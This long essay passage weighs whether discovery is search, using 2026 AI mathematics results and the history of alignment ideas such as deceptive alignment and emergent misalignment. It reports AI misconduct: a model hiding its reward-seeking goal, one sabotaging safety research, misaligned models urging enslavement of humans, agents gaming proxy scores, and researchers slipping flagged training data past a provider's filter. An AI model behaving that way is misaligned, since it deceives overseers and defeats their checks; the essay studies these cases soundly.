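The year's three most striking results all concern the Riemann zeta function. The function takes a point on a plane and returns another point. The points where it returns zero, its *zeros*, determine how far the primes stray from their expected distribution. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859, is that these zeros all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, the *critical line*. It implies, for example, that the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a trillion, about 38 billion, is off by at most 1.1 million.

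By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros are on the line. In August Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced that an unreleased version had raised this to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and this time one instance, the coordinator, spent a day and a half directing about 60 others.

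Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* traces what happened. Claude wrote this account itself, so it has some of the weakness of Simon's recollections of his own discoveries. But it relies on complete logs, and it corrects two places where the coordinator's later summaries credited the wrong agent.

The route began when the coordinator asked an agent to construct a mathematical object whose existence would prove the hypothesis. The agent reported that it couldn't, because a quantity that had to be positive was often negative. The coordinator did nothing with this result for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for more ideas. It then saw that the obstacle might be useful. A related object called the *Weil form*, which can be computed from the primes, may be positive in some directions and negative in others. Zeros off the critical line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair produces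 a negative direction. The coordinator therefore asked a new agent to bound the number of these zeros by counting negative directions.

The new agent found that this could not work, because the calculation can miss negative directions, so finding few of them doesn't rule out zeros off the line. The agent then counted positive directions instead. A zero on the line gives one positive direction, and a pair of zeros off the line gives one positive and one negative.

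Suppose there are 100 zeros. If they are all on the line, there are 100 positive directions, and each pair off the line reduces that number by one. If the primes guarantee at least 75 positive directions, at most 25 pairs are off the line, which leaves at least 50 zeros on it. The agent showed that the primes do guarantee about three-quarters, so at least half of the zeros are on the line, which already beat the record.

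Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator briefed another agent and recommended what turned out to be the wrong approach. After an hour and a half without output and an hour of numerical experiments, the agent departed from the brief and wrote down a new inequality with a five-line proof. Four minutes later a technical fault ended its run. The coordinator found the file, identified the new inequality and restarted the agent, which reached two-thirds. A small refinement raised the figure to 67.2 per cent.

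Of the 60 agents, 30 made unsuccessful attempts on the hypothesis, two supplied the core ideas, and 13 refereed or rechecked claims. The coordinator told nearly all its research agents to test their arguments on functions that resemble zeta but for which the hypothesis is false. An argument that also proves the hypothesis for these functions must contain a mistake. This is an excellent heuristic because it eliminates a bad idea before anyone has to find the faulty step.

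James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide" (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*). He saw no way to get from that result to the full hypothesis.

The August result supports the search view better than any of the early programs. It looks like the chain of small searches in Simon's account of his work on word frequencies. It also includes changes of representation and goal, which critics say a search can't produce. Nobody had asked Claude for a theorem about the proportion of zeros; the coordinator suggested one as a goal when it wrote the brief about negative directions.

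Critics can still point out that a person posed the problem and mathematicians supplied the concepts. Claude's paper on the result credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, though his guidance was mostly encouragement. The Weil form is decades old, and the crucial fact about primes was a published theorem. Maynard's "new real idea" was a new way to use these, and stating it required no new concept.

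Kitano proposed that a machine could make up for poor judgement by trying everything, but the first session produced 650 failed ideas and nothing that ended up in the final argument. The second session did better with far fewer attempts because agents could build on one another's failures.

### October: old ideas in a new combination

On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is that the zeros are all at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, but the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from it.

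Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn and other number theorists then worked through the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one has none. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it uses.

This should make us more sceptical when experts say that a problem can't be solved without a new concept. They may have failed to find a solution that uses the concepts they already have, as seems to have happened here to the people who knew the subject best. On the search view, the way to find such a solution is to search through combinations of known ideas. But the result doesn't help answer the harder question of whether a search can produce a new concept, because this problem turned out not to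 need one.

A list of 377 successes also gives little evidence of how often such systems fail. The mathematician Terence Tao complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that companies announce their successes but often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much people helped. He points to a fairer test called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved without ever posting the solutions online, and experts referee the answers. For seven of the ten problems in the second batch, at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. So the October results can't all be lucky successes picked from a huge number of failures.

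### November: the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A week earlier, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035.

Alpöge had wanted to work on the problem since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful for it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his account, which is fairly clear about who did what. The account's timeline runs from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to 16 November.

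The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial for which every solution is a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions. The argument doesn't carry over easily to whole numbers, because mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

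Alpöge had seen two different ideas work in a simplified setting and thought they could be combined. He writes that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and that Claude then took over. The new setting uses *theta lifts*, operations that turn highly symmetric functions on one space into such functions on another. Each lift imitates one more repetition of a root, so a chain of lifts can replace Stepanov's repeated roots. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians. He writes that Claude had "far outpaced" him by the end, and admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used.

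So a person chose the problem, the analogy and the setting, and the machine did most of the work that followed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone. The August attempt seems to support him, since Claude had little more than encouragement then and didn't prove the hypothesis. But by November Claude could also build on OpenAI's October results, and may itself have improved, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to Alpöge.

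Of the three cases, this one best supports the critics, because a person took the step that they say a search can't take. The support is not very strong, though, because Simon would have recognised Alpöge's heuristic, which was to find a solved problem that resembled his own and ask what could replace the missing part. In August, the coordinator had also found a productive way to restate a problem without a mathematician's help. A person chose the setting in November, but that doesn't show whether a machine could have chosen it.

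### What 17 million lines of code leave unexplained

Claude's written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge looked at its first theorem, which began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. He decided to publish only the version in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which every step has to follow from the axioms by explicit rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step.

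The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. The communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, took a day to certify it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. People also had to confirm that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar-looking statement. Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition, which experts had already examined carefully. Even the best goal test in science works only if people have stated the goal correctly.

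The proof is correct, but so far it explains very little. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* shows how much was left to explain. Within two days Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had used AI models to produce this 265-page guide for human readers. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements. It proves none of these outright, so readers still have to rely on the code for them.

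In the mutilated checkerboard problem, for example, an exhaustive search proves that the dominoes can't cover the board, but counting colours both proves this and shows why. Alpöge seems to see his own proof somewhat like this. According to McBurnett, he thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts and that any real difficulty means "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

If he is right, both sides have a point. A search can succeed without the concepts that would make a problem easy, so the critics are wrong to think that discovery always requires such concepts. But they are still worth having, and a search that stops at the first correct proof isn't designed to find them.

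The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians must be able to understand and share a proof, and that it should give them insight. On their account, proofs are special because they let you see that a theorem is true without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, any mathematician can check an ordinary proof alone. Someone who runs Lean on 17 million lines doesn't have to trust Alpöge, but still has to trust the software.

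They are right about what is missing, but "empty" is too strong. As Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", which now hold without the "if". An intelligible argument can also be wrong, which makes it worse than a correct one that is unintelligible. Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, released a 940-page proof of the hypothesis at about the same time. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

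The code has also become less opaque. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new version written with Claude, which has about 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to a broader form of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems. People may soon understand the proof, and they are already building on it, which we wouldn't expect if the triumph were empty.

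Tao had anticipated this problem in August, when he wrote that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. He argues that solving open problems, which mathematicians usually describe as their goal, was only ever a proxy for several goals, including new techniques, trained students and a better understanding of the subject. It was a good proxy while proofs were hard to find, because a person who found one usually had to learn a lot on the way and could teach it to others. A machine that optimises for proofs alone can find them without advancing the other goals.

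Tao divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the textbooks in its best form. AI has sped up the first two enormously, so proofs pile up before the later stages. Sites such as a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for.

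He wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining and refereeing. As a rule of thumb, he thinks people should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. By that standard Alpöge's proof wasn't ready to publish, and Alpöge more or less agrees, since he has promised to study the argument and write it up properly.

The rule would slow down the use of true results. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis to prove a theorem about primes has no reason to wait for the textbook. But Tao's diagnosis is important well beyond mathematics, because the better a machine gets at passing a goal test, the more it matters whether the test measures everything people wanted.

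### An enzyme system that still needed a laboratory

Outside mathematics and programming, the goal test is usually slower. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses and biologists use to edit genes. Together the agents did nearly 20,000 hours of work.

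In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes did. A database can show that some genes resemble others, but to learn what the enzymes do, biologists have to produce them, test them in cells and repeat the experiment often enough to tell an effect from ordinary variation. These experiments have to wait for cells to grow, which adding more agents doesn't speed up.

Credit for finding the system is also disputed. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that it doesn't train Claude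 on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

For now this case supports neither side. The agents clearly searched a large space quickly and found something that looked interesting. But if people steered them towards it, critics can repeat their objection to BACON. It is also hard to judge how much of a discovery this is until laboratory work shows what the enzymes do. *Sage-Taiyi*'s improvements to reaction yields were more convincing, partly because a chemist can measure a yield soon after the reaction ends.

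### Tasks with a test and tasks without one

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

Even in mathematics, no program can tell whether a reader has understood why a theorem is true, though Lean can reject a false step. The same model that worked out a chain of √X theta lifts wrote 250,000 pages that its co-author considered unreadable. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often give too much detail on trivial steps and too little on the interesting ones. He adds that even very polished writing can be hard to learn from, because an awkward passage in a human proof often shows the reader where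 the difficulty is.

The gap probably has two causes. During a search, a reliable test lets a system discard thousands of bad candidates without asking anyone. During training, developers can automatically reward a model for every answer that passes a test, so it gets far more practice at tasks that have one. The second cause suggests that the gap could persist even as models improve, though it isn't fixed. Tao expects AI to get considerably better at explaining proofs, and the guides to the Riemann proof that appeared in November were largely written by AI. The coordinator's work in August was also partly open-ended, since no program could score its decision to reinterpret a failed attempt as a tool. But it could be wrong about most of its decisions and still succeed, because each one eventually led to a claim that somebody could check.

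Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, makes much the same distinction as Kapoor and colleagues between tasks that can be definitely tested and tasks that can't, but he is far more worried about the testable ones. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Parts of alignment research can also be tested this way, including experiments in which agents try to raise a score.

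## How were the main ideas of alignment research found, and what does each view predict for AI?

Some of the people behind the main ideas in alignment research have described how they came up with them. If the hard part was answering a clear question, AI agents should be able to take over much of this work. If it was noticing the question or finding a way to study it, that would support Simon's critics. Three ideas make good test cases because each was difficult in a different way.

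### Mesa-optimisation

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until it scores well on some measure. Good scores show that the network did well on the training examples, but not what it is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made this point in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, a 2020 interview. He used the term "does-the-right-thing abstraction" for the assumption that the finished network is trying to score well.

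*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes two kinds of objective. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well on the *base objective*, which the developers choose. The network it finds might itself search, for example by comparing possible plans and picking the best. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and calls the standard by which it picks plans its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective comes out of training without anyone writing it down, and it only has to produce good scores during training.

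Their simplest example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. In training, all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, it might skilfully navigate to the red object. Hubinger and colleagues called the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective *inner alignment*, and the problem of matching the base objective to what people want *outer alignment*. They were particularly worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a network understands the base objective and pursues it in training only because doing so serves a different objective.

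Hubinger and colleagues explained the idea by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, and it produced human brains, which make plans. But people mostly don't care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Training corresponds to natural selection, the network to the brain, and the mesa-objective to what people want. As in Gentner's analogies, only the relations carry over. They offered the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen, but wrote in a footnote that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny".

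Hubinger had already come across the problem at a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where people were discussing "optimization daemons". The 2019 paper replaced this term because it had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and made the network sound like a person. The paper also defined the new concept more carefully. For example, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching.

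Much of the work, then, consisted of separating ideas that people had conflated. Joseph Black had done the same for heat when he distinguished its quantity from its intensity. One could describe the steps as search operators, with one applying an analogy, another splitting a concept, and another ruling out a misleading case. But it is hard to say what the goal test would have been. Black could check his distinction by mixing liquids and measuring the temperature, while readers of the 2019 paper could only assess its argument.

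When asked on the podcast AXRP (2021) whether a network would store its goals separately from its beliefs and plans, Hubinger said that "we just have no idea what we're talking about" on such matters, and then gave his best guess. He also said that he and his co-authors had never claimed that their list of ways the two objectives could differ was complete.

Since then, some of this work has become experimental. In 2024, Evan Hubinger led a team at Anthropic that studied *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned (AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*). In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the alignment researcher Owain Evans describes a later Anthropic experiment on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When asked about its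 goals, the model wrote in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model produces before it answers, that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible but that people wouldn't like this. It then answered that its goal was to be a helpful assistant.

This is strikingly close to deceptive alignment, and Hubinger and colleagues deserve credit for describing the danger years earlier. But it doesn't show that the model was a mesa-optimiser. By their definition, that depends on what happens inside the network, which behaviour alone can't establish. Evans thinks such cases fit a different account, in which the model plays a character with human-like motives, much as a job applicant may feign enthusiasm for a company. Nobody has fully answered the question in the seven years since the 2019 paper made it possible to ask it clearly.

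### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023 a team at OpenAI had the opposite difficulty: the question was clear, but nobody could do experiments on it. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to judge it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this problem was "difficult to empirically study today", since no AI system was yet that far ahead of the people supervising it. Earlier researchers had mostly worked on theory and toy problems, or studied people supervising models weaker than themselves.

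The team kept the relation between supervisor and student and replaced the people. As OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) puts it, "can small models supervise large models?" They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Next they trained a large model, the student, on these labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called their score the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

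PGR = (student's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − small model's accuracy)

Suppose the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the large one 90 per cent when it learns from correct answers. If the large model learns from the small model's answers instead, its PGR is 0.5 if it reaches 75 per cent and 0 if it only reaches 60.

A large student model may do better than its supervisor because it already knows a lot from its earlier training, so the labels may only need to show it which task people want done. But it could also learn the supervisor's mistakes. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much larger GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80 per cent when the team also rewarded it for making confident predictions. The results were much worse when the student had to learn which chatbot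 answers people prefer, which is the task closest to how developers train assistants.

The hard part was finding the set-up. Once it existed, searching was easy, because anyone with two models could try a training method and measure the result without recruiting people as supervisors. Like the idea of a mesa-optimiser, the set-up had precursors. Training one model on another's labels was a standard technique, and an earlier proposal called "sandwiching" used more and less expert people in a similar way. The team also used the same familiar heuristic as Alpöge, which was to turn to a similar problem that was easier to work on.

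But no score can measure whether the resemblance is close enough. Burns and colleagues named two ways their version might be too easy. Future models will probably have learned in detail how people make mistakes, so they may learn to imitate a human supervisor's errors, whereas GPT-4 was less likely to have learned how a small model goes wrong. GPT-4's training data also included many examples of people doing these tasks well, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to train a future model on. Calculating the PGR also requires the correct answers, which nobody will have when people supervise superhuman models. A method could therefore score very well and still fail with human supervisors.

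The idea has nevertheless become a standard research problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well the student can do. It finds that these limits come mainly from the quality of the supervisor and from what the student is trained to optimise, and warns that a student trained too long will pick up its supervisor's mistakes. Because results on the problem can be scored, it was also a natural choice for Wen, Qiu and colleagues to hand over to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of those colleagues, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had helped to invent the problem in 2023.

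Raising the PGR is a very different job from inventing it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how AI might gradually take over alignment research. In the early stage, agents optimise against metrics while people set the targets. Agents come up with ideas like weak-to-strong generalisation, and metrics like PGR, only in a later stage, a division Csikszentmihalyi would presumably have made too.

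### How Betley found emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and his colleagues came across emergent misalignment while studying something else, as he recounts in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*. In October 2024 they had just submitted a paper on whether language models can describe behaviour they have learned in training. To strengthen it, Betley went back to a failed experiment, in which they had planned to train a model to write code with security flaws and see whether it could describe this behaviour. The examples came from Sleeper Agents, one of the model-organism projects of Hubinger's team.

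The experiment had failed because OpenAI, whose model they were using, automatically checked training files and blocked theirs. Betley removed examples with telltale names such as "evil_payload". Then he asked GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 100 how suspicious each remaining example would look to a layman, and looked for the cut-off that kept the most examples while still passing the check.

While trying out the trained model, he asked it how aligned it was with human values. It rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. He says he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. When he told his colleague Anna Sztyber, she suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. They then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

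This became the 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues on *emergent misalignment*. A small amount of extra training (*fine-tuning*) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model behave badly on topics unrelated to code. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the control experiments in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the flaws alone weren't responsible, and it seemed to matter that the model slipped them to a user who hadn't asked for them.

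Betley thinks they were very lucky, and lists ways they could have missed the result. He could have given up on the blocked file. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak. Even the published version of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time, so you need 14 answers for an even chance of seeing one.

Most of this case seems to fit the search view, although the discovery came from a question unrelated to the experiment's goal. Everything after the first odd answer looks like the heuristic Simon attributed to Fleming and built into KEKADA. Betley expected the model to rate itself as it had before, and it didn't. He and his colleagues checked whether the result was real, found out how far it extended, and then varied the training data to look for the cause.

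Betley can't explain the remaining step, the off-topic question itself, but a machine might not need an explanation. A program could ask every newly trained model a thousand unrelated questions, twenty times each, and have another model flag any answer that differs from what the original model would say. Kitano's proposal to try everything works best when each trial takes this little compute. Evans says his team later found by accident that training a model on nineteenth-century bird names could make it answer as if it were living in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The program might have caught this too. Somebody would have had to put questions about values and inventions on the list, but a long enough list would probably include them.

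### Did anyone see it coming?

Before publishing, Betley's team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans, whom Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's praise of Hitler and its hostility to humans. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect.

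The survey was a clever precaution, because many people said after publication that the result was obvious. Evans called it "a little survey" in 2026, so it is only a rough measure of how surprising the result was. He knew of no theory that had predicted the result. One commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it and was still surprised. Mowshowitz gives him only a little credit, because Fraser's prediction was just that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

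The respondents had an easier task than a researcher choosing an experiment, because they could see the result and only had to recognise it as plausible. If they couldn't do that, they would probably not have chosen the experiment in the hope of getting that result. This is a problem for the view that AI can't do alignment research until it matches the judgement of human experts, because here that judgement would have been little help. But Betley's team still had to realise that a strange answer in a chat window was worth several months of their time, which took excellent judgement.

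### From a surprise to a measurement

Other researchers soon made the surprising result a routine subject of study. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect in reasoning models that learned by trial and error. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of prompts on other topics. The Anthropic experiment with the model that learned to cheat used methods much closer to the company's real training, and the model went on to sabotage safety research.

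Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Soligo and colleagues find that being bad in general is a more stable and efficient solution for a network to learn than being bad only at one task. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an "evil persona" makes the effect look more mysterious than it is. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the training examples got more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation, so the figure is stronger than a typical layer would give, though they found the same pattern in many other layers. Rewriting training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice,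 without changing the content reduced the effect by about half.

So experts had failed to predict the effect, but it became fairly predictable within two years, once somebody had found the right quantity to measure. As with BACON, the correlation is easy to calculate when you have both columns of data, but nobody would have made the column for evil answers before Betley's discovery.

The new measurements also have problems. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) retrained a misaligned model on good financial advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 examples and then resisted attempts to misalign it again. They then noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment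 rate can stay low while particular behaviours change a lot.

Evans gives an example of how a low rate can mislead. His team trained a model on recipes that were harmless unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they also included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question specified the maritime industry. It would have had an excellent score on a standard set of test questions with nothing about the sea in it.

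### What each view predicts

An AI agent told to reduce a misalignment rate could easily end up with a model like that one and report success. Simon's view and his critics' lead to different expectations on several points, including whether the agent would notice the problem. It's best to derive these expectations from the arguments themselves, because some of the relevant experiments have already appeared and anyone could now choose predictions to fit the results.

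If discovery is search, agents should succeed wherever they have a reliable goal test that is easy to run, in alignment as in mathematics. They should have done well on weak-to-strong supervision from the day it had a score, provided the score is reliable, and poorly on mesa-optimisation in 2019. If Kitano is right, agents that can make many more attempts can rely less on good judgement. Wen and colleagues suggest this too when they write that it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". But a search finds whatever passes the test, so on Simon's view we should expect more cases like EURISKO's self-promoting heuristic where the test is only a proxy.

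Csikszentmihalyi, Chalmers and the other critics held that people make the decisive contribution when they frame the problem. If so, an agent told to raise the PGR will find better training methods, but it won't check whether a small model is a good stand-in for a person. It will build its methods from published ones, because those make up the space it searches. And because searching for answers doesn't test whether the problem is well posed, the agent will keep working on one that isn't.

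| If the search view is right | What would count against it | If the critics are right | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents succeed wherever there is a cheap, reliable test | Agents with plenty of compute get stuck on a well-scored problem that people then solve | Agents improve answers but keep the framing they were given | An agent restates the problem unprompted, and this leads to a result that the old version ruled out |
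| More ideas and more compute make up for weaker judgement | Extra attempts stop helping, while a few ideas picked by experts do better | Agents reuse and combine methods from the literature | An agent succeeds with an approach that is missing from a list experts drew up beforehand |
| Agents game the score where it is only a proxy | Long searches against a weak proxy keep improving the property people care about | Agents don't notice that a problem is badly posed | Agents report a hidden flaw without being told to look for one, and seldom raise false alarms |

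The two sets of predictions are often compatible. Both sides expect that an agent could get a high PGR by cleverly combining published methods, so that result can't decide between them. The most informative tasks are ones where the supplied framing is wrong. Rao and colleagues' first data set, in which the good answers were long and the bad ones short, would make a good task of this kind. An agent could be given the data and asked to find out how quickly a misaligned model recovers. It might report a quick recovery, or it might notice the difference in length, as Rao and colleagues eventually did.

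Gaming also needs careful interpretation, because an agent that exploits a flaw in a test has, in a sense, discovered that the problem is badly posed. If it uses the flaw to raise its score and doesn't mention it, the search view's prediction has come true. The critics' prediction is at best half right, because the agent found the flaw but didn't treat it as a reason to change the question. If the agent reports the flaw and proposes a better test, the critics are wrong about that case.

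The prediction about the literature is the hardest to test because almost any method looks like a combination of known ones in hindsight, so experts would have to write their list in advance. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* provides some indirect evidence. It describes a test in which testers gave seven models the main finding of an alignment paper, and each model proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. For one paper, the models together found all eight findings that the testers had hidden. For a 2026 sequel to the emergent misalignment paper, they found only two of seven. Most of the five they missed concerned *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this context. Even when the testers revealed one of these findings, the models did little better on the others.

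That is roughly what the critics would expect, since the models did well when the next steps were conventional and badly when they required a less obvious connection. But the test covered only four papers, and it counted a good idea as a miss if the researchers hadn't pursued it. It also didn't compare the models with human researchers. The experts in Betley's survey failed to recognise a result they were shown, so researchers who saw only the main finding might not have guessed the other five experiments either.

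## What happened when AI agents were given alignment problems with a score?

In two studies from 2026, researchers working with Anthropic let AI agents not only propose follow-up experiments but also invent methods, run the experiments and analyse the results. They called each agent an *automated alignment researcher* (AAR) because it works with little human direction. In April the agents worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, and in August on ten familiar ways models misbehave. Both problems came with a score, so the search view predicts that the agents would do well, and by those scores they did.

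### April: nine agents and one number

Wen and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers to the same question, the kind of task on which weak supervision had worked badly in 2023. The score was again the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 90 per cent, a student that reaches 67 per cent has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 89 per cent has a PGR of 0.97.

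Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store. They never saw the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

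The 0.23 is weak evidence of what people could do with the same effort. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. But the problem wasn't easy, since the research group EleutherAI had tried several ways to improve on the basic method and only one showed signs that it might help consistently.

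One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the small model as an unreliable witness. Suppose the small model prefers answer A, and the method estimates that it is right 70 per cent of the time on questions of this kind. The large model, before any training, gives A only a 20 per cent chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines the two opinions:

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

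So B is now more likely to be right, even though the supervisor chose A. The large model trains on the corrected labels. The method then uses the large model's improved guesses to re-estimate how reliable the small model is, and repeats the process.

The statistics behind this are decades old. Another method, which Wen and colleagues describe as "alien", keeps the training examples whose labels agree with those of similar examples, with similarity measured by the large model's internal representation. The combination is unusual, but its parts are familiar too. This fits the prediction by critics of the search view that agents would combine methods from the literature. But agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Like the experts who failed to foresee emergent misalignment, they would have been poor guides to what was worth trying.

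### Vague directions helped and detailed ones hurt

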